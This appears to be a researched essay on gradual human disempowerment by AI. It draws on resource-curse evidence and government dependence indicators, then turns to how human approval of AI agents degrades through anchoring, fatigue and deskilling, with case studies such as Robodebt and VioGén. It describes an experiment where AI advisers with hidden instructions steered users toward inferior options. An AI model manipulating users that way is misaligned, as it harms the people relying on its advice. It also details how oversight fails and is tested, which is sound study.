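Later work has mostly supported the finding that oil income harms democracy. Lall (2017) used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data and also found a harmful effect after oil industries were nationalised. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) blamed much of the dispute on poor revenue data. With better data, it found a large effect, which came from changes in government revenue rather than from a country's resource income as such. But *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) used several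 other methods and measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect.

Another way to test the idea is to see what happens when oil production falls. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, democracy scores were about 9 points out of 100 higher, relative to the general trend among these countries. Before the peak, scores had been flat relative to the same trend, which makes it less likely that the countries were already changing for other reasons.

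In the countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years, while protests for democracy increased. This fits the idea that rulers who need taxpayers have to listen to them. It also fits the simpler explanation that rulers who run out of money are easier to pressure.

### What oil suggests about a state that lives on AI

Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about countries that already hold free elections, and the evidence on oil is much weaker for those countries. Andersen and Ross note that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* lists studies in which oil made democracies more stable and others in which it did not. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* gives the United States and Canada as examples of countries that stayed democratic while resource money helped them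 industrialise.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who gets the money first. A ruler with a state-owned AI company and a secret budget would look much like an oil-rich autocrat after 1974. A parliament that taxed many private companies under published rules would be safer, although the companies might become powerful enough to influence it. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a new source of revenue should not by itself make a country less democratic in the long run. On both accounts, a country would do better to have working elections before the money arrives.

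Oil is an imperfect comparison for AI because oil revenue mainly replaces taxpayers. Even the richest oil states need soldiers, clerks and engineers, although some hire many of them from abroad. AI could replace those people as well, so the evidence from oil may understate the danger. But unlike an oil field, which stays where it is, an AI company may be able to move its profits to another country. Some governments could lose revenue from taxes on wages without gaining much from AI, and they might have to bargain harder with the people they can still tax.

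### Measuring dependence

A dependence indicator measures how much a government or firm needs people's work, taxes, spending or obedience. Four of these indicators are fairly easy to track, but all four can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of income at around 60% of GDP in the United States and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in the early 2010s, before modern AI could have caused the fall. It was just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, dominant companies and the way statisticians treat the self-employed. A fall concentrated in the jobs and industries that use AI most would be better evidence of AI's effect than a fall in the national figure.

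Wages could badly mislead people about how close AI is to replacing their work. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for some time as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

One indicator is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got about 35% of its revenue from payroll taxes, which fall on earnings, and 49% from individual income taxes, which fall on both earnings and investments. So wages supplied between 35% and 84% of the total, probably nearer the top. Taxes on company profits supplied about 11%. The share from wages can fall because of a tax cut or a good year on the stock market. In 2025 it fell slightly because tariff revenue more than doubled.

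Household spending is around 70% of output in the United States but only about 40% in China, mainly because China saves and invests so much. A low share therefore does not show that machines have replaced consumers. A boom in building data centres would also lower the share. If households spend 70 out of a total output of 100 and companies then add 10 of new investment, the household share drops to 64%, although households are buying as much as before.

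The household share shows how much businesses need customers, but it would also stay high if those customers lived entirely on government payments and so depended completely on the government.

The United States had about 3.5 million people on active military duty in 1968 and about 1.3 million in 2024. In between, the Vietnam War and the Cold War ended, conscription stopped, and equipment improved. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 in 2025, mainly because the administration wanted it smaller. Governments can also replace staff with contractors, which lowers the staff count without changing how many people they need to govern and keep order.

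It may be more useful to count the people whose cooperation a particular order requires. If closing a city's streets takes 2,000 police officers, a few hundred refusals could stop it, but if it takes 50 operators and a fleet of drones, the government needs to find only 50 willing people. The Italian soldiers who obeyed the king in 1943 and the Soviet troops who would not save the coup in 1991 had this power to refuse, but a national headcount would not have shown whether they would use it.

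These indicators also overlap. A drop in labour's share of income usually reduces revenue from wage taxes, so the two shouldn't count as separate warnings.

### A simulation with dates

Some writers have tried to estimate when people will lose the ability to recover their influence. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments that use artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. In this scenario, AI-run media keep officials busy with the latest outrage, so they neglect long-term problems, delegate more to the AI and gradually lose the skill to question its recommendations. In the baseline simulation, the process becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years.

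The main equation is short:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is people's capacity to challenge and change the AI's recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate. $U_t$ is 1 if they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. The two rates of decay are $\delta$, for delegation, and $\alpha$, for disuse. Sahoo counts the loss as irreversible once $C$ falls below a threshold, but does not give the threshold's value.

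Nothing in the equation can make $C$ rise. If people delegate everything from the start and stop practising, capacity shrinks by the same percentage every year. The last column below shows how long it takes to fall to an illustrative threshold of 5% of its starting level.

| Sahoo's scenario | $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Lost each year | Sahoo's date | Years to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3% | 2% | 5% | 40–50 years | 58 |
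| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 17% | 15–20 years | 16 |
| Aggressive | 15% | 15% | 30% | 8–12 years | 8 |

The dates therefore follow directly from the assumed rates of decay. Capacity has to collapse in any model that allows only losses, so its collapse in all three scenarios does not support Sahoo's claim that the end point is robust. If training and hiring restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 23% of its original level at the baseline rates. That would still be a serious loss, but capacity would never fall to the 5% threshold.

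The evidence for the rates is also weak. Sahoo cites an article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" to support a monthly skill loss of 10% to 20%. In a check against the US budget, Sahoo treats $150 billion of prevention spending in 2007 as about 86% of all federal spending, when it was less than 6%.

Sahoo's list of things to measure is more useful than the dates. It includes how long experts in long-term policy stay in their jobs, how much slower human decisions are than AI recommendations, and how often people challenge those recommendations. Staff records could show fairly easily how long the experts stay. The number of challenges is as hard to interpret as an override rate.

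### Objections and replies

If AI systems do what their users want, people could use them to protect their own interests. A citizen with a capable AI adviser could read a 900-page bill, find the clause that harms her and organise thousands of others to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people. But they argue that society could gradually change in ways nobody wanted even if every AI system obeyed its user, because companies and governments would also have capable AI advisers, and more money to spend on them.

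An adviser of this kind would help most with the problem Aghion and Tirole described, in which people lose real authority because they know too little. It would help less with a loss of bargaining power. The citizen might understand the bill perfectly and still have nothing the government needs except her vote, and how much that matters depends on whether the vote still decides who governs.

Voters can probably influence governments even when they are not economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet politicians in most rich democracies are nervous about cutting their pensions. Voters could similarly demand a share of AI profits, and shareholders would receive some of those profits directly.

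Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not guarantee power when the economy changes quickly, since England's landowners lost ground to industrialists despite being far richer at first. Pensioners may be a misleading example. They have working children, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day, so a government that mistreated pensioners would anger people it does need.

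These replies show only that redistribution could fail. Timing probably matters a lot, because voters who secured a legal right to a share of AI profits while employers still needed their work and governments still needed their taxes would have more to bargain with than voters who waited. The oil evidence is also somewhat reassuring for established democracies, although none of them has tried to operate with hardly any taxpayers, workers or soldiers.

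Another objection is that the thesis is hard to refute. Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth and prosperity might hide the loss of influence, so good economic news does not count against the thesis, while bad news seems to confirm it. They also admit that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a whole society serves its people. The claim that the loss is permanent could be tested only after it was too late to act on the result.

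The third premise is easier to test than the whole thesis. Suppose labour's share of income and the share of government revenue that comes from wages both fell sharply in a dozen democracies over ten years. The premise would look doubtful if those governments still lost elections, obeyed courts and changed policies most voters disliked as often as governments elsewhere. It would look stronger if they did these things less often, and the change was largest where dependence had fallen most. Researchers could choose and record the countries and measures now, before anyone knows the result.

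## When does a human approval stop being a decision?

An approval stops being a decision when the proposal determines the outcome regardless of what the approver would otherwise have chosen. Experimenters can test for this by randomly giving similar people different proposals and counting how often their decisions follow the proposal, though nobody can rerun history to do the same with a king or a parliament. In a recent trial where an AI agent made the proposals, participants usually followed them, yet more than half thought the conclusion was more their own than the agent's.

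### A trial with a hidden coin

People usually assume that the agent does the work and the expert makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. They used Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the trial.

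Participants spent about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative, which wanted to know whether to extend its advisory programme or close it. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and another was whether to weight farms by production or count them equally. A coin flip secretly set which answer the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had instructions to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

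The participants chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time by chance, so the 86% figure overstates its influence. On average, participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin determined about 72% of these choices.

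Another coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favoured. This mattered much less, shifting the participants' recommendations by about 20 points, which could have been chance. But the agent may already have influenced the recommendation through the choices that led up to it. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which answers the agent had favoured, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample. If the result holds up, a manager who delegates the method but keeps the final decision has less control over that decision than she thinks.

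The participants remembered most of their choices accurately. When they had to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking people whether they made a decision themselves is therefore a poor way to find out whether they did.

Both answers in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have made the work much better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. One cooperative might gladly accept the agent's influence in return for better, faster work. That influence is more worrying if thousands of analysts use the same agent and it pushes them all in the same direction. The trial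 also had a procedural weakness: the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

### When the adviser has a bad aim

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sabour, Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three inferior ones. Some participants talked to a neutral AI adviser, and others to one with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option.

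The hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If one person in five would have preferred it anyway, multiplying the odds by five means more than half would. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial problems and 20 for emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. Also giving the adviser established influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile, which an ordinary adviser might not have.

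Advice doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), some of the 572 participants had to decide how to split real lottery winnings with charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or not at all. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. People probably have a fairly settled view about their own money and a much less settled one about how to weight farms in a dataset. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal who already knows what she wants doesn't need the agent's advice.

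### Anchoring on the proposal

Anchoring means a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they see. In an older study that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they followed the altered prices as much as the students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it. In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer's markings, and the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the markings.

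An AI agent presents arguments along with the anchor, which makes its influence harder to judge, because changing one's mind after a good argument is part of making a decision. In the coin trial, however, the agent could evidently have argued just as persuasively for the other side. Participants who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. According to IT之家, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would resist.

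### Fatigue as volume grows

People who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue and cites reports of it among users of coding agents. It is a position paper that reviews other people's evidence and contains no new measurements.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue could do. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity $C$ and then gets steadily worse:

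$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of actions the reviewer has looked at so far, and $r$ is the chance of catching a dangerous one. With a capacity of 25, $r$ is 100% up to the 25th action, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. An AI filter scored each action and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the filter sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, it sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not yet evidence about real people.

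Reviewing fewer proposals helps only if the filter selects them well. Suppose 100 proposals include 10 bad ones, spread evenly, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. A reviewer who looks at all 100 catches 5.6 bad ones on average. If the filter sends the reviewer a random half, that falls to 4.4. If it sends a half that includes 9 of the bad ones, the reviewer catches 7.8. The improvement comes partly from the filter having already made many of the decisions.

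Results from real workplaces are encouraging on this point. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails for security analysts and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, so an outside replication would help. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI decided which mammograms needed one reader and which needed two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. Both tasks have right answers that people can eventually check, so they can find out whether the AI filters well.

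### Losing the skill to review

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies linking long-term AI use to overreliance and weaker critical thinking, and worry most about beginners, who may never learn the skills needed to check the machine.

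The best direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had started using AI to find growths during the procedure. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before they started using AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other changes could explain some of the fall. Still, a drop of a fifth within months among doctors this experienced is a serious warning.

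Expertise seems to help people find outright errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals as they used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. The experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could check the agent's output. Anthropic also found, in records of Claude Code use, that people who know the subject recover more easily from errors.

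This result differs from the coin trial, where expertise gave no reliable protection, because the job test included invalid answers that an expert could notice. The coin trial offered only defensible answers. An organisation that keeps its experts can therefore expect them to catch blunders, but should not assume they will notice when defensible answers consistently lean one way.

### Four measures of a live approval

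An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers still decide anything can measure four things fairly easily.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness | When results arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A log of approvals and refusals | Refusals still happen | Careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate | At once |
| Time per decision | Timestamps and the length of each file | Nobody could have read the file | A slow approval may still follow the proposal | At once |
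| Reversals on appeal | Records of appeals | Particular decisions were wrong | Most people never appeal | Months or years later |
| Seeded-flaw test | Planted proposals with known errors | How many such errors reviewers catch | Reviewers may suspect a test | Whenever somebody runs one |

The override rate has the weakness described earlier. A short time per decision is good evidence that the reviewer did not read the file, but a long time is much weaker evidence that she made the decision herself. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 1,500-word file takes around six minutes. A reviewer who approves it in 20 seconds has not read it, although she may have read a summary. Participants in the coin trial spent about an hour on their analyses and still let the coin settle most of their choices.

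People choose which decisions to appeal, so the reversal rate on appeal may not match the error rate across all decisions. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients or doctors appealed about 10% of the treatment requests that private Medicare plans refused in 2022, and that the plans reversed about 83% of those refusals, in full or in part. That reversal rate is consistent with only about 8% of all refusals being wrong, if every unappealed refusal was correct, or with about 83% being wrong, if unappealed refusals were as bad as the appealed ones. It also misses almost all wrongful approvals, because people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour.

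The seeded-flaw test is the only one of the four in which somebody knows the right answers beforehand, but it covers only part of a reviewer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding things human oversight can achieve. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. Planted errors test the second. To test the first, an organisation could switch the system off for a day and see whether its staff can still do the work. To test the third, it would have to compare the results of staff and system working together with the results of each working alone.

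### How airports and laboratories test their reviewers

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes seeded-flaw tests for people who approve AI agents' work. It cites the coin trial as a reason and points to two fields where American regulators already require something similar.

The Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags at airports. When a screener reports one, the machine shows that it was a test. This gives the agency a record of each screener's hits and misses. Undercover testers also try to carry banned items through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and searches, so the result does not show how well screeners read X-rays.

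Clinical laboratories receive test samples whose contents only the organiser knows. They have to analyse these alongside patients' samples and can face sanctions if they fail. The staff usually know which samples are tests, because they arrive separately, and would be tempted to take extra care with them. The rules therefore forbid a laboratory to analyse a test sample more times than it would a patient's.

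Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded-flaw tests probably overstate how many real flaws reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They may try harder, since a reviewer could lose her job for missing a planted flaw, while a real flaw she misses may never come to light. People also find more of what they expect to find. When Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Similarly, a reviewer who hears that this week's files include planted errors expects more errors than she does in her ordinary work, so she will probably miss fewer.

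Rare, unannounced tests reduce this problem. The planted proposals have to look like ordinary ones and arrive at ordinary times, and somebody has to stop any approved fake before it takes effect. Airport screening doesn't need that last safeguard because its fictitious weapons exist only on a screen, but a fake loan application could lead to a real payment.

### What 10 out of 40 means

Suppose an organisation plants 40 bad proposals over a few months and its reviewers reject 10, a catch rate of 25%. With so few tests, the 95% interval, which allows for luck, runs from about 14% to 40%. If they had rejected 100 out of 400, it would run from about 21% to 29%.

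The organisation should also check how often the same reviewers reject sound proposals, because someone who rejects a quarter of everything without reading it will catch a quarter of the planted flaws. Reviewers who reject 25% of the flawed proposals and 2% of comparable sound ones are probably exercising some judgement, while those who reject 25% and 24% probably aren't.

Combining the catch rate with the override log gives an estimate of how many bad proposals were approved. If the reviewers also rejected 12 real proposals for good reason, and they catch a quarter of the bad ones, then there were about 48 bad proposals and about 36 were approved. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, the number approved could be from about 18 to 73. The estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

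For early warning, the change in the catch rate matters more than its level, but small tests detect only large changes. With 40 planted proposals in each period, a fall from 20 caught to 10 is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 14 to 10 could easily be. To detect that smaller drop, from 35% to 25%, reliably, an organisation would need more than 300 planted proposals in each period.

Planted flaws also have to be real flaws. When Turan had a language model judge the 125 coding actions as different reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer rated 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. If competent people disagree that much, a reviewer who approves a planted action may simply have a different opinion.

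An easier way to detect slipping standards is to show reviewers the same item again months later. This can work even when nobody knows the correct rating. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated research ideas, including one that never changed. Its average rating rose by 0.61 points out of 10.

None of these tests would have detected the agent's influence in the coin trial, because the agent proposed nothing wrong. To detect such influence, an organisation would have to do as the experimenters did and randomly vary the system's recommendation in cases where either answer is acceptable, then see how closely decisions follow it.

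### Changes that restore some independence

The most obvious remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other designs that made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. As a group, the three designs made people rely less on wrong advice than when it was simply shown with an explanation, but people still sometimes relied on it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the system less often, even when it was right. More independence can therefore lead to more errors if the machine is usually better than the person.

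Many participants in the coin trial gave up positions they had already taken, which is another reason for caution. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because the researchers did not assign people to take a position first. The researchers suggest, according to IT之家, that agents ask for the user's view first or give the strongest case for both sides, but they did not test either approach.

Explanations help reviewers when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly using mazes, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check. A busy reviewer has little reason to check an explanation if that takes as much work as solving the original problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and regular practice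 without AI. These are sensible ideas from aviation and similar fields, but their paper does not test how much they would help people who supervise AI agents.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that work on such designs focuses on the official who uses the system and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. Even if a judge or caseworker exercises excellent judgement, that person may have no way to question how the system framed the case. A reviewer who reads every file carefully still needs to hear from them, because the file may leave out what matters most.

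Reviewers also tend to dislike the steps that keep their judgment independent. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A manager who goes by staff satisfaction or files per hour will be tempted to remove those steps. The date an organisation drops a required pause or a written first opinion is easy to record, and it comes before any fall in the catch rate.

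## What do the signs show in governments that use AI?

The best records of officials working with algorithms come from police forces and welfare agencies, mostly because something went wrong there and an inquiry, auditor or court investigated. In the one large system with a published figure, police officers left 95% of the algorithm's scores unchanged. In Australia and the Netherlands, harmful schemes ran for years after government lawyers had objected. Most of these systems were simple formulas, so they are better evidence of how officials behave than of what modern AI can do.

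### Spain's police risk scores

When a woman in most of Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form in a system called VioGén, which estimates her risk of further violence. According to Martínez Garay's University of Valencia report, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), the form had 35 risk indicators and the ministry kept the formula secret. Under the current rules, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the system assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme, each with compulsory protective measures. The officer can raise the level but not lower it.

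Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers left 95% of the system's scores unchanged. The figure comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also reports. One of the best-known measurements of how often officials overrule a government algorithm is therefore more than ten years old, and the interior ministry has since rewritten the form and the rules.

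The 95% could come from officers who agreed with the scores or from officers who hardly looked at them. An officer who thinks a score is wrong could also overrule VioGén less visibly, by changing an answer on the form instead of the result. The form asks, for example, whether the man is exaggeratedly jealous, and two police officers told the Valencia researchers that almost every item needs some judgement. The rules let officers complete the form as often as necessary before the case goes to a judge, within 72 hours. An officer could even lower a score this way, and the change would not count as an override. An observer would need the earlier drafts of the form as well as the last one to detect it.

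Police may often be right to keep VioGén's score. In a study of 407 cases that Martínez Garay reviews, 3 of the 211 women VioGén rated at no appreciable risk reported new violence within three months, compared with 17 of the 196 it rated at some risk. A later study found new violence in 13.6% of cases with police protection and in 38.7% of 194 cases that police had closed without protection. The study drew those 194 cases from women who later filed a new complaint, so they were probably in more danger to begin with.

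In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of VioGén because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). These four deaths cannot show whether the system works, because 90% of the women in the study of 407 cases were in the two lowest levels, which the ministry has since merged. Even if the ratings contained no information, three or four of any four victims would probably have had a low rating.

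A better test would use the rating of every woman killed after making a complaint, but the Valencia researchers could not find those ratings on the websites of the two responsible ministries. Eticas offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit, but it never took place. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that the government refused to open the algorithm to outside audit. Eticas therefore had to work from limited data, as The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes.

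Spanish prisons use an even simpler tool, a table of ten risk factors from the early 1990s. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 provincial court decisions in 2024 that cited the table as a compelling reason to grant or refuse temporary release. Several of these decisions went against the prison's own recommendation. Such citations are one of the few signs of an algorithm's influence that outsiders can count.

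But a judge may cite a score to justify a conclusion reached some other way. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals seem to agree with RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison risk tool, in the great majority of cases. Defence lawyers told the Valencia researchers that prison staff used RisCanvi to justify decisions they had already made. If the lawyers are right, staff could agree with the tool this often without deferring to it.

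### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme left officials with much less to do. From July 2015 to November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It took people's yearly income from tax records and often averaged it, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

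Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops working and claims benefits for the second half. Her A$26,000 income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the official inquiry, notes that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

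Ministers held the formal authority to approve the Robodebt scheme. In December 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January and February 2015 their department warned the Department of Human Services that the scheme it had proposed might need new legislation. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, reports that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document on 20 February that mentioned this possibility, and agreed to have a full proposal drawn up. The version that reached the cabinet did not disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and the royal commission into the scheme found it misleading. Morrison rejected the commission's criticism of him. The cabinet approved the scheme without being told the fact most likely to have made it refuse. Queen Victoria had tried to prevent this kind of omission when she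 told Palmerston to state clearly what he proposed.

Staff used to check about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. Under the automated scheme, the department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, and the people who received them had to prove that they owed nothing. In early 2017 the government said that about a fifth of them had done so. This is the closest published figure to the share of the scheme's outputs that were changed, and welfare recipients did most of the correcting.

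The failure was visible long before the government admitted it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an Australian regulator's overview, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also ruled against averaging many times. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Reversals on appeal are usually a poor measure of the error rate, but here a handful would have been enough warning because the department was using the same method on hundreds of thousands of people.

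The commission recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Such a body could have asked to see the rulings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a more sophisticated system. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications for childcare benefit, and an official reviewed the riskiest. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no explanation of the score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority had broken the law by using whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a factor in the model. A reviewer who didn't know that nationality had raised a score could not correct for it.

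The model caused only part of the harm. Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as an unpaid part of the childcare fee, and the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019 that the law required this. Fraud investigators also treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used a particular childminding agency. Someone monitoring only the model would have missed both practices.

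A lawyer at the tax authority wrote in March 2017 that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman called for compensation that August. A parliamentary committee confirmed the scale of the injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

| | VioGén | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
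|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Police officer, who can only raise the score | Ministers and the human services department | Tax officials |
| Share of outputs changed | About 5% in a 2014 study | About a fifth of first letters led to no debt | No known figure |
| Time per case | Up to 72 hours for the final form, with no figure for the minutes spent | Little or no staff time for many debts | No known figure |
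| First known internal legal warning | – | December 2014 | March 2017 |
| Official recognition | – | November 2019 | December 2020 |
| Delay | – | Almost five years | Almost four years |

In both welfare cases, a lawyer inside the government saw the problem years before the government acknowledged it. Overruled or ignored legal objections may therefore be one of the best early warning signs, but governments usually keep legal advice confidential.

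### What simple formulas imply for present systems

Even a simple system can evidently take over a decision from staff, especially when its answer is the default and the staff are busy. The psychologist in charge of VioGén described it to AlgorithmWatch as a "simple algorithm", and Robodebt's averaging needed only division. Current systems benefit from the same conditions, and they can also produce arguments for their recommendations, as Claude Code did effectively in the trial with the hidden coin.

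Language models will probably make different errors from Robodebt's. Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so one tribunal member could find it by hand, and the finding applied to everyone. A language model's mistakes can depend on how somebody worded the case or which version of the model was running, so overturning one decision may reveal little about the next. A vendor can also update a model without the official noticing, whereas a formula stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

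On the other hand, a capable model would probably make fewer crude mistakes. It could read the student's payslips and might well flag that averaging would misstate her income. But experiments have shown that reviewers are worse at finding errors when errors are rare. A government that replaced an old formula with a good model should therefore expect fewer overrides, both because there is less to correct and because its staff have stopped looking for errors. The override rates under the old formula cannot show how much each would contribute to the drop.

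### Targets approved in seconds

The shortest reported approval times come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

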